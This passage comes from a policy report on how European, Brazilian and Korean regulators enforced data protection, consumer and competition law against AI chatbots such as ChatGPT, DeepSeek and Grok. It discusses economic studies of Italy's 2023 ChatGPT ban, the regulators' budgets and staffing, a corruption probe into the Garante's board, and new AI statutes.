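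Days before the Rome ruling, a Luxembourg court also annulled a large data protection fine, the €746 million penalty on Amazon for targeted advertising, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum. The court largely agreed that Amazon had broken the rules but found that the regulator had not properly assessed fault and proportionality. The Italian fine was annulled on different grounds, jurisdiction, but in both cases the company won on how the authority had reached its decision.

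Consumer fines carry a similar risk. The AGCM fined Telepass, an Italian toll-payment company, €2 million for not telling users that it shared their data with insurers. In late June 2026, the Court of Cassation upheld the annulment of this fine because the AGCM had never consulted the Garante (Sarzana, 2026, *Sezioni Unite della Cassazione*). The ruling doesn't threaten the hallucination settlements, which concern warnings, not personal data. But if the AGCM wanted to pursue a chatbot company over its use of people's conversations, it would now have to ask the Garante first and wait a reasonable time for an answer.

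The Garante's position has improved since the Rome judgment. imgpress' *La Cassazione rafforza i poteri del Garante privacy* (2026) reports three Court of Cassation rulings that should reduce unfounded appeals against the regulator but also confirm that it has a deadline for bringing charges. The rulings would probably not have saved the OpenAI fine, which was overturned on a different point.

Changes to the products have lasted better than the rulings. OpenAI asked the Rome court to annul the 2024 decision, but not the April 2023 conditions that led it to add a privacy notice, an opt-out and an age gate. The Cross-Border Data Forum points out that these changes affected a product used by hundreds of millions of people and did not require a fine. It gives Ireland similar credit. Meta resumed training in 2025 with output filters and better notices, and X ended the court case over Grok in September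 2024 by agreeing to permanently stop using the disputed data.

### What the Italian ban cost

Economists have used Italy's four weeks without ChatGPT as a natural experiment, because similar countries kept access. Most use difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in those countries from the change in Italy over the same days. This removes the effect of any slowdown common to all of them.

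In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) studied more than 8,000 users in Italy, Austria and France of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They reported that Italian users' output fell by about 50 percent in the first two business days after Italy's ChatGPT ban and then recovered.

The headline figure covers only the chance that a user would publish a release, a finished version of a program that others can install. On a given day, about 2.4 percent of users with an employer or other organisation on their profile did so, and the ban lowered that by 1.2 percentage points. Broader measures of their activity showed no significant change, and users who listed no organisation were unaffected.

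The same economists replaced that paper in 2024 with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, which covers over 36,000 users and adds Spain to the comparison. It compares the four working days before the ban with the four after. Overall output did not change significantly, although Italians closed about a third fewer "issues" (bug reports and requests attached to a project).

Less experienced users, those who joined GitHub in 2017 or later, did better without ChatGPT. Their chance of producing anything on a given day rose by about 10 percent for two business days, and project owners accepted more of their suggested edits. The economists attribute this to beginners losing time on code they can't tell is faulty, but acknowledge that ChatGPT may simply have been a distraction.

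Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, found nearly the opposite over a longer period. They followed 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal for 16 weeks, from eight weeks before the four-week ban to four weeks after it ended. During the ban, Italian users' productivity fell by 6.4 percent and their use of new programming languages fell by 8.4 percent. Access to ChatGPT increased beginners' productivity the most.

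They argue that four days are too few to judge work that goes through cycles of design, coding and testing. That is plausible, and both results could be right if beginners benefit briefly from writing their own code and then miss the help. But a longer window also gives other events more time to affect the countries differently. The 9.6 percent rise in code reviews and discussions after the service returned is hard to attribute to ChatGPT alone, because they measure it against the weeks before the ban, when Italians also had ChatGPT.

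Many Italians also found a way round the block. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects* uses data from other EU countries to estimate what would have happened in Italy without the ban. On the first working day, Google searches about VPNs, which hide a user's location, were 52 points above that estimate on a 100-point index, and they averaged about 21 points above it for the week. Use of Tor bridges, hidden entry points to an anonymity network, rose by about 9 percent. Searching for a VPN doesn't prove that someone used one, but the Tor figures measure actual use. Since some users kept their access, the studies probably understate the effect a complete block would have had.

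Studies disagree about which substitutes Italians had during the ban. Kreitmeir and Raschky treat Google's chatbot Bard as available, but Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023) report in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* that Google did not launch it in Europe until 13 July 2023. If Bard was unavailable, Italian programmers had fewer substitutes than the GitHub studies assume, though GitHub Copilot still worked.

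### Share prices and analysts

Bertomeu and colleagues studied how investors reacted by matching 228 listed Italian companies with 228 others in Europe of similar size, profitability and industry. Shares in the Italian companies most exposed to generative AI, in information and in professional and technical services, did about 9 percent worse during the ban. Smaller and younger companies did about 7 percent worse than larger and older ones. The Italian market as a whole showed no significant reaction.

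Four weeks without ChatGPT cannot explain a 9 percent fall in share prices. If a company's shares cost 15 times its yearly profit, losing a month's profit would reduce its value by only about 0.6 percent. Either investors expected longer-lasting harm, such as continued Italian restrictions on AI, or some of the fall had another cause. Prices did not rebound in the two months after ChatGPT returned, which fits the fear of further regulation better than the loss of the tool.

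The researchers' work on financial analysts has a stronger design because it compares Italian and foreign analysts who cover the same company, so news about that company reaches both groups. The published version, *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), found that analysts in Italy issued fewer earnings forecasts during the ban and that forecasts became less accurate.

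All these studies measure the short-term effects of losing one chatbot that was four months old. They don't show what would happen to a country after years without such tools, when companies might have moved staff abroad or switched to other products. They also don't estimate the value of what Italians gained, such as the right to keep their data out of training. Most of the remedies in the table left the service running, so the studies are mainly relevant to Italy's two bans of 2023 and the blocks on Grok.

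### What gives a regulator leverage

A regulator's leverage depends on the business a company expects to do in its country, which may have little to do with population. Brazil's market size probably explains much of its regulator's leverage, but size doesn't explain why DeepSeek negotiated its app's return in South Korea and not in Italy, which has more people.

App stores give regulators limited control over AI services. Apple and Google run the stores, and in both Italy and South Korea DeepSeek withdrew its own app while its website kept working. Removing an app hurts a company most when the app has just reached the top of the charts. Regulators have more control if they can block the service itself, as Indonesia and Malaysia could and Italy's Garante could not.

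OpenAI and Luka both obeyed the Garante's orders without having an office in Italy, so local staff and assets matter mainly when a company decides to resist. An office can even reduce a regulator's leverage, as OpenAI's Irish subsidiary reduced the Garante's.

A company's wish to stay in the market is the best predictor of the four, but the reasoning is circular if that wish is inferred from the company's compliance. Evidence from before the regulator acted avoids this problem. OpenAI had begun selling subscriptions two months before the Italian order, while DeepSeek disclaimed any interest in Italy a day before the ban. A more systematic test would record paying customers, local advertising and local-language versions at the time of each trigger, and check whether they predict how the company responded.

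A company's response also depends on how burdensome the demand is. DeepSeek settled only with the AGCM, whose requirements for warnings and translation were much easier to meet than the Garante's demand that it stop processing Italians' data.

Regulators also have less leverage once a service is back. OpenAI met the Garante's first seven conditions in 17 days, when ChatGPT's return depended on them. The information campaign was due 17 days after ChatGPT came back, and OpenAI never completed it to the Garante's satisfaction. This may be partly because a campaign is harder to organise than a form.

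### Actions that led nowhere

The table includes only cases in which an authority took visible action. At least six European data protection authorities were looking into ChatGPT in 2023, but only Italy's restricted the service or published a final decision on the launch. An average time to act calculated from the table therefore leaves out the five or more authorities that never took a measure.

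In every column, this selection makes the regulators look better than they were. Fast orders make the news, but authorities don't announce the inquiries they quietly drop. An official's remark to Christakis that a decision on OpenAI was ready became public only because Christakis wrote about the call. Failed enforcement is just as easy to miss. Monitors, not the authorities, revealed that the Turkish order against Grok's X account had not been enforced.

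Successes can go unreported too. DeepL corrected its privacy notice during a Korean inspection, and Ireland's DPC tries to change products before they launch, when there may be nothing to report. Unreported failures probably outnumber unreported successes, because an authority has good reason to publicise a result and little reason to publicise the lack of one, but no one has counted either. Authorities could make a count possible by publishing every inquiry they open into an AI service, with its date and outcome. The PIPC's compliance figures come closest to this, but they leave out inquiries that found no fault.

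## Money, independence, cooperation and new AI laws

The Garante's president, acting alone, signed the order that halted Replika. A short urgent order takes few resources, but checking whether the company kept its promises, defending a fine in court and starting to investigate the next service take far more. To do this every year, an authority needs steady funding, staff who can test software and a board that people trust.

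### Staff and budgets

Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) had 295 staff at the end of 2025 and €29.12 million for the year, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026). Italy's Garante had 182 people in service and 16 more on contract, and took in €48.0 million, according to its *Relazione annuale 2025* (2026). The DPC had about a hundred more people on roughly 60 percent of the money, and it is the lead authority for many of the largest technology companies in Europe.

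The Garante's finances tightened in 2025. The Italian state cut its transfers by more than €3 million, while the Garante's spending rose by €6.8 million, mostly to pay staff it had hired in late 2024. By law the Garante should receive half of what its fines bring in. The state collected €37.7 million from them in 2025, so half would have been almost €19 million, but the Garante received only €2.7 million.

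The DPC gets nothing from its fines, which go to the Irish state. Its largest in 2025, €530 million against TikTok, was 18 times its budget. This arrangement protects the DPC from the suspicion that it fines companies to pay its staff. The Garante is open to that suspicion under the Italian rule, and it still depends on the yearly state budget.

Brazil's ANPD began work in November 2020 with 36 posts, and everyone who worked there was on loan from another public body, according to its *Relatório Anual Circunstanciado 2025* (2026). Figures that the ANPD presented to the Chamber of Deputies show 50 civil servants in 2021, 141 in 2024, when it stopped Meta's training, and 157 in 2025, or 218 people including contractors and interns.

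The government has since authorised 213 temporary hires and created 200 permanent specialist posts. Palhares and Villela (2026), who write for a law firm, estimate in *Cronologia* that the ANPD could have more than 400 people in 2026. But in September 2025 the government also made it the authority for a new law protecting children online, which took effect in March 2026, and it has since taken on checks under the Marco Civil. The permanent specialists must first pass a public examination, so the new work has probably arrived before them.

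### The AI caseload

Ireland has published the fullest account of its AI work. Its Data Protection Commission (DPC) dealt with companies over about 180 AI products and services between 2021 and 2025, according to a report it released in September (Data Protection Commission, 2026). The companies included OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Apple, TikTok, X and DeepSeek. AI now takes up a quarter of the DPC's contact with companies, and 79 percent of that share concerns generative AI (Linkomies, in *Ireland DPC prioritises AI and prepares to issue a report*).

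Most of these contacts ended in recommendations. The most common subject was probably what companies tell people, since transparency came up in 72 percent of the supervision team's decisions (Woollacott, 2026, *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements*). Some companies thought they had good reasons to say little. For example, a bank's fraud detector works less well if fraudsters know about it. The DPC answered that explaining a system afterwards does not excuse a company from explaining it beforehand.

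In March 2025 LinkedIn told the DPC that it planned to train generative AI on its European members' data from November. After the DPC raised concerns, LinkedIn decided to use less data from a shorter period, improved its notices and strengthened its measures for keeping out under-18s. It also added filters for sensitive material, including trade union content. The DPC stressed that it had not approved the training or found it lawful, and it required LinkedIn to report within five months of the start of training.

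The figure of 180 covers products the DPC discussed, whether or not they changed. Companies started 43 percent of the DPC's 352 direct supervision contacts with technology firms in 2025, and those that ask for advice may be the most willing to take it. Formal action is much rarer. The DPC announced three new inquiries in 2025, including one into X's use of Europeans' data to train generative AI.

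In Italy, by contrast, the Garante's AI unit received two complaints and six reports from the public in 2025, out of 6,604 complaints and 115,275 reports across the whole authority. Of those 115,275 reports, 104,433 were automated reports of unwanted sales calls. The AI unit's numbers understate the work because other departments also handle AI cases, but they suggest that the Garante has to find many of its AI cases itself. In 2025 it issued a temporary limitation against the company behind ClothOff, an app based in the British Virgin Islands that makes fake nude pictures of real people, according to the Garante's *Relazione sull'attività 2025* (2026).

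South Korea's PIPC chooses its cases in batches, the largest of which had 11 providers. That is far fewer than Ireland's 180 products, but PIPC staff tested what DeepSeek's app transmitted, which takes longer than reading a company's description of its product.

AI also adds to regulators' work outside AI cases. New cases at the DPC rose 45 percent in 2025, to 16,160, and the commissioners noted that many people had used AI to write their complaints, which made the files longer and more complicated. Court cases also add to the load. LinkedIn appealed in November 2024 against a €310 million fine over targeted advertising, and a year later the Irish High Court was still hearing preliminary questions.

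### The investigation of the Garante's board

Article 52 of the GDPR requires data protection authorities to be independent. On 15 January 2026 Italy's finance police searched the Garante's headquarters. Rome prosecutors were investigating the president, Pasquale Stanzione, and the other three board members, Ginevra Cerrina Feroni, Agostino Ghiglia and Guido Scorza, over alleged embezzlement and corruption (Roberti and Jones, *Italy's privacy watchdog, scourge of US big tech, hit by corruption probe*, 2026). Police seized phones and computers (Prima Pagina News, *Roma*, 2026).

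Cimmarusti's *Searches at the Garante della Privacy* reports that prosecutors suspect the members of claiming expenses unrelated to their office and misusing an official car. They also suspect that the board gave the airline Ita Airways only a formal sanction and received executive-class loyalty cards worth €6,000 each. The airline's data protection officer in 2022 and 2023 belonged to the law firm that Scorza had founded. None of the allegations Cimmarusti describes involves an AI company.

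Stanzione told reporters he was "absolutely serene" and would not say whether he would step down. The opposition 5-Star Movement called on him to resign. The board had already refused to resign during an earlier wave of press reports in late 2025, according to Civile.it's *The Privacy Crisis in Light of Recent Events in Italy*. When the Garante presented its annual report to parliament on 2 July 2026, it listed Stanzione, Cerrina Feroni and Ghiglia as board members, but no longer Scorza. ADVANT Nctm's *2025 annual report of the Italian Data Protection Authority* (2026) notes that the board's term ends in 2027.

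The Garante had meanwhile planned at least 40 inspections for January to July 2026, partly with the help of the finance police (datenschutz notizen's *Reading between the lines of the Italian DPA's 2026 inspection plan*), the same force that searched its offices.

Verfassungsblog's *Independence as Immunity* (2026) uses the case to argue that EU judges have spent years protecting data protection authorities from governments, but nobody has built an equally strong check on the authorities themselves. Members can then use their independence to avoid scrutiny, it says, and an authority can spare a company without visible favour by letting a deadline pass. In the essay's example, a Meta case could have led to a €44 million fine, but the Garante reduced the fine, which then fell altogether because of alleged delays. The essay proposes a European ombudsman to investigate members' conduct and finances,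 but not their decisions, and compulsory peer reviews of each authority.

The proposal is sensible, but the essay treats allegations that no court had tested as evidence of systemic failure. Missed deadlines may also result from too few staff, which more audits would not fix. The essay also says the Garante leads many cross-border cases, where a failure would harm people in other countries, but by the Garante's own figures it led 15 of 583 such cases in 2025.

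Replacing the board early, the obvious political remedy, could weaken the authority's independence. *Sull'indipendenza del Garante Privacy*, a paper on reform of the authority, relies on a 2014 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice to argue that governments must not use reorganisation to cut short members' terms. Otherwise a government that disliked a decision could reorganise the authority and appoint someone else. An outside audit of expenses avoids this problem because it doesn't affect the members' terms or their rulings.

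The investigation weakens the Italian regulator's credibility in AI cases. A foreign company that wants to resist an Italian order can now point to it, even though it has no bearing on whether a chatbot checks its users' ages. OpenAI did not need that argument because it won in Rome on jurisdiction alone.

### Joint statements and shared files

Privacy authorities have issued several joint statements on AI. In early 2025 the DPC signed a declaration with its counterparts in South Korea, Australia, France and Britain. The Garante and twenty other authorities later backed one on trustworthy data governance for AI. It promotes privacy-friendly design and cooperation between regulators.

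In September 2025 the PIPC hosted the Global Privacy Assembly, the worldwide meeting of data protection authorities, in Seoul. The Garante co-sponsored a resolution there on using personal data to train AI. The resolution states that data protection law applies fully to AI and lists five principles: a proper legal basis, limited purposes, minimal data, transparency and accuracy. The authorities also promised to coordinate enforcement better and share their experience of generative AI.

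None of these texts gives an authority a new power or opens a case. They also don't resolve the main legal dispute, which is whether companies can rely on legitimate interest for training. A panel on legal bases at the same Seoul meeting showed that authorities still disagreed about this. They could all sign up to "a proper legal basis" because they did not have to specify which one.

Cooperation produces more when the law requires it. Under the GDPR, the DPC sends other European authorities the plans that American companies have shown it, including plans to train generative AI. The Garante helped assess two large social media companies' training plans through this process. In 2025, the Garante received 330 voluntary requests for assistance from other authorities and sent 54. The DPC also consulted its peers while it negotiated LinkedIn's changes.

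Under the same system, complaints can also end without a ruling. Two Italians complained in 2024 about a social media company's plan to train its model on public posts. The Garante passed both complaints to Ireland, which proposed in August 2025 to close them because the company had postponed the plan and never carried out the processing. The Garante closed them that November. People who complain before training starts may therefore have to complain again if the company revives its plan.

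From April 2027 a new EU regulation will set common procedures for these cross-border cases and let authorities settle some complaints early. That should shorten the queue, though it may mean fewer rulings that other companies can learn from. National authorities will keep their emergency power under Article 66 of the GDPR, but the Garante did not use it in 2025.

Some of the most useful cooperation has been informal, as when Brazil's competition authority cited Italy's WhatsApp order.

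### Pressure from Washington

In July 2025 President Donald Trump announced a 50 percent tariff on Brazilian goods, citing, among other reasons, how Brazil's courts had treated American social media companies. In August he threatened new tariffs on countries whose digital taxes and regulations, in his view, discriminated against American technology companies. In November South Korea promised, in a joint statement with the United States, not to discriminate against American companies in its digital rules.

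These disputes concerned taxes, platforms and court orders to social networks, and little connects them directly to a chatbot case. Regulators in Brazil and South Korea kept acting. In January 2026, Brazil's CADE suspended Meta's ban on rival chatbots, and three Brazilian bodies told X to stop Grok's sexualised images. South Korea's PIPC issued recommendations to OpenAI that September. The clearest suggestion of an effect comes from India, where Sinha linked the ministry's mild tone over Grok to the Washington political connections of X's owner.

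Successful trade pressure would be hard to detect. An authority that drops a case for fear of tariffs has no reason to say so, and one that issues a recommendation instead of a fine can look merely cautious. If an authority's penalties were too light for its findings, without explanation, only in cases against American companies and only after a threat, that would be better evidence of pressure than a minister's remark.

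### Whether existing law is enough

Supporters of relying on existing law can argue that it is quick to apply and has strong enforcement. The Garante acted against ChatGPT four months after the chatbot's launch, while the EU was still negotiating its AI Act. General laws set duties, such as telling people what happens to their data, that apply even to products legislators did not foresee. These laws already have investigators, appeal courts and large fines. In the Grok episode, Japan used a law written for AI but could only ask for improvements, because the law had no penalties.

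On this view, a shortage of staff and money does more harm than gaps in the law. The Garante took nineteen months to go from its emergency order to a fine, and more staff might have let it finish before OpenAI gained a lead authority in Ireland. A new AI statute would not have shortened that investigation, and might have lengthened it by adding another body with a claim to the case. Italy's consumer and communications regulators already disagree over whether DeepSeek is a search engine.

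The best argument for new law is that existing law does not cover some harms. Suppose someone downloads a free model and asks it how to break into the control system of a water plant, and it answers accurately. The answer reveals no personal data, misleads no consumer and is not published on a platform, and the model's developer may have no dominant position to abuse. The police can prosecute the person who attacks the plant, but no data protection, consumer or competition authority can require the developer to test the model for such abilities before release, share the results or hold the model back.

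Even where existing law applies, an authority has to frame its concern in terms of the law it enforces, and the resulting case may not address that concern. The Garante took up Replika because the app gave children unsuitable replies, but the breaches it found concerned privacy notices, legal bases and age checks. Luka could have fixed the privacy notice without changing the app's replies. The age checks were close to the Garante's original concern, but in other cases the breaches may be less closely related to what prompted the investigation.

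Both arguments are largely right, because they concern different harms. Authorities have the powers they need to deal with false answers, misused data and the exclusion of rivals, but often lack the staff. They lack powers over dangerous capabilities, so extra staff at the Garante would not help there. A country that wants to deal with such capabilities needs a law that covers them, engineers who can test a model, and some leverage over the developer, which is probably in the United States or China. A national law cannot directly supply the engineers or the leverage.

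### What the new statutes add

Three of the countries in this report have passed or drafted general AI laws, and all three leave the regulation of personal data to the authority that was already responsible for it.

| Country | Law | Main additions | Who enforces them |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026 | Notice to users that a service uses generative AI; labels on its output; risk management for models trained with very large amounts of computing power | Ministry of Science and ICT |
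| Italy | Law 132 of 2025, in force since October 2025 | Parental consent for under-14s to use AI; a new crime of harming someone by spreading deepfakes | The national digital and cybersecurity agencies oversee AI under the EU's AI Act; criminal courts try the new offence |
| Brazil | Bill 2338 of 2023, which the Senate passed in December 2024 | Banned uses; duties for high-risk systems and for large general-purpose models | The ANPD, as coordinator of other regulators |

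Korea's AI law goes furthest towards regulating dangerous capabilities, because its duty to manage risk depends on how much computing power was used to train a model, whether or not the model uses personal data. But its fines are capped at 30 million won (about $20,000), and the government promised not to impose any for at least the first year. Large providers risk far larger fines under the older data protection law, which lets the PIPC take up to 10 percent of revenue in the worst cases.

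Italy's additions respond more closely to its own cases. The rule on under-14s gives Italian officials a direct basis for acting on a concern they had to pursue through age checks at Replika and ChatGPT. The deepfake offence applies to the person who spreads the image, so it would apply more easily to a Grok user than to X. The law leaves the Garante's powers unchanged but gives supervision under the AI Act to two government agencies, neither of which has the Garante's guarantees of independence.

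Brazil's Senate did the opposite and put the ANPD at the centre of the new system. That would keep AI and personal data under one authority, which has already dealt with Meta and X. But the ANPD is still hiring its first permanent staff, and AI would be its third large task, after personal data and children's safety online.

Ireland shows that the change can be slow even with a law in place. According to the Data Protection Commission's *What is the DPC's role to regulate Artificial Intelligence?*, the DPC has functions under the EU's AI Act and Ireland's own AI act of 2026, but its powers to supervise and enforce depend on further legislation. Until then it has to rely on the GDPR, as it did with LinkedIn.

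### ChatGPT comes under Brussels

On 31 August 2026 the EU added ChatGPT to the list of services that face closer supervision under the Digital Services Act. Reddit and Roblox were added the same day, the Singaporean broadcaster CNA reported. These services must assess each year the risks they pose to, for example, fundamental rights, elections, public health and children. They must also reduce those risks and pay for independent audits. The duties start four months after the Commission notifies the company, so they should apply to OpenAI from around the end of December.

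This moves power from national regulators to the European Commission. Only the Commission can enforce these extra duties, and it can fine a company up to 6 percent of its worldwide turnover. Italy's Garante had already lost most of its power over OpenAI to Ireland's DPC.

The new duties cover more than the GDPR does, since a risk to elections or public health need not involve anyone's personal data. But they apply to ChatGPT because it is a service with many users in the EU, and a model that people download and run themselves involves no such service to supervise. The AI Act requires developers of the largest models to evaluate and reduce serious risks, and it also leaves enforcement to the Commission.

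The European Commission also has a source of money that the Garante and the DPC lack. The Digital Services Act lets it charge the companies on its list a yearly fee to pay for their supervision. But the Act caps the fee at a small share of each company's net income, so a provider that makes a loss may pay nothing, however much supervision it needs.
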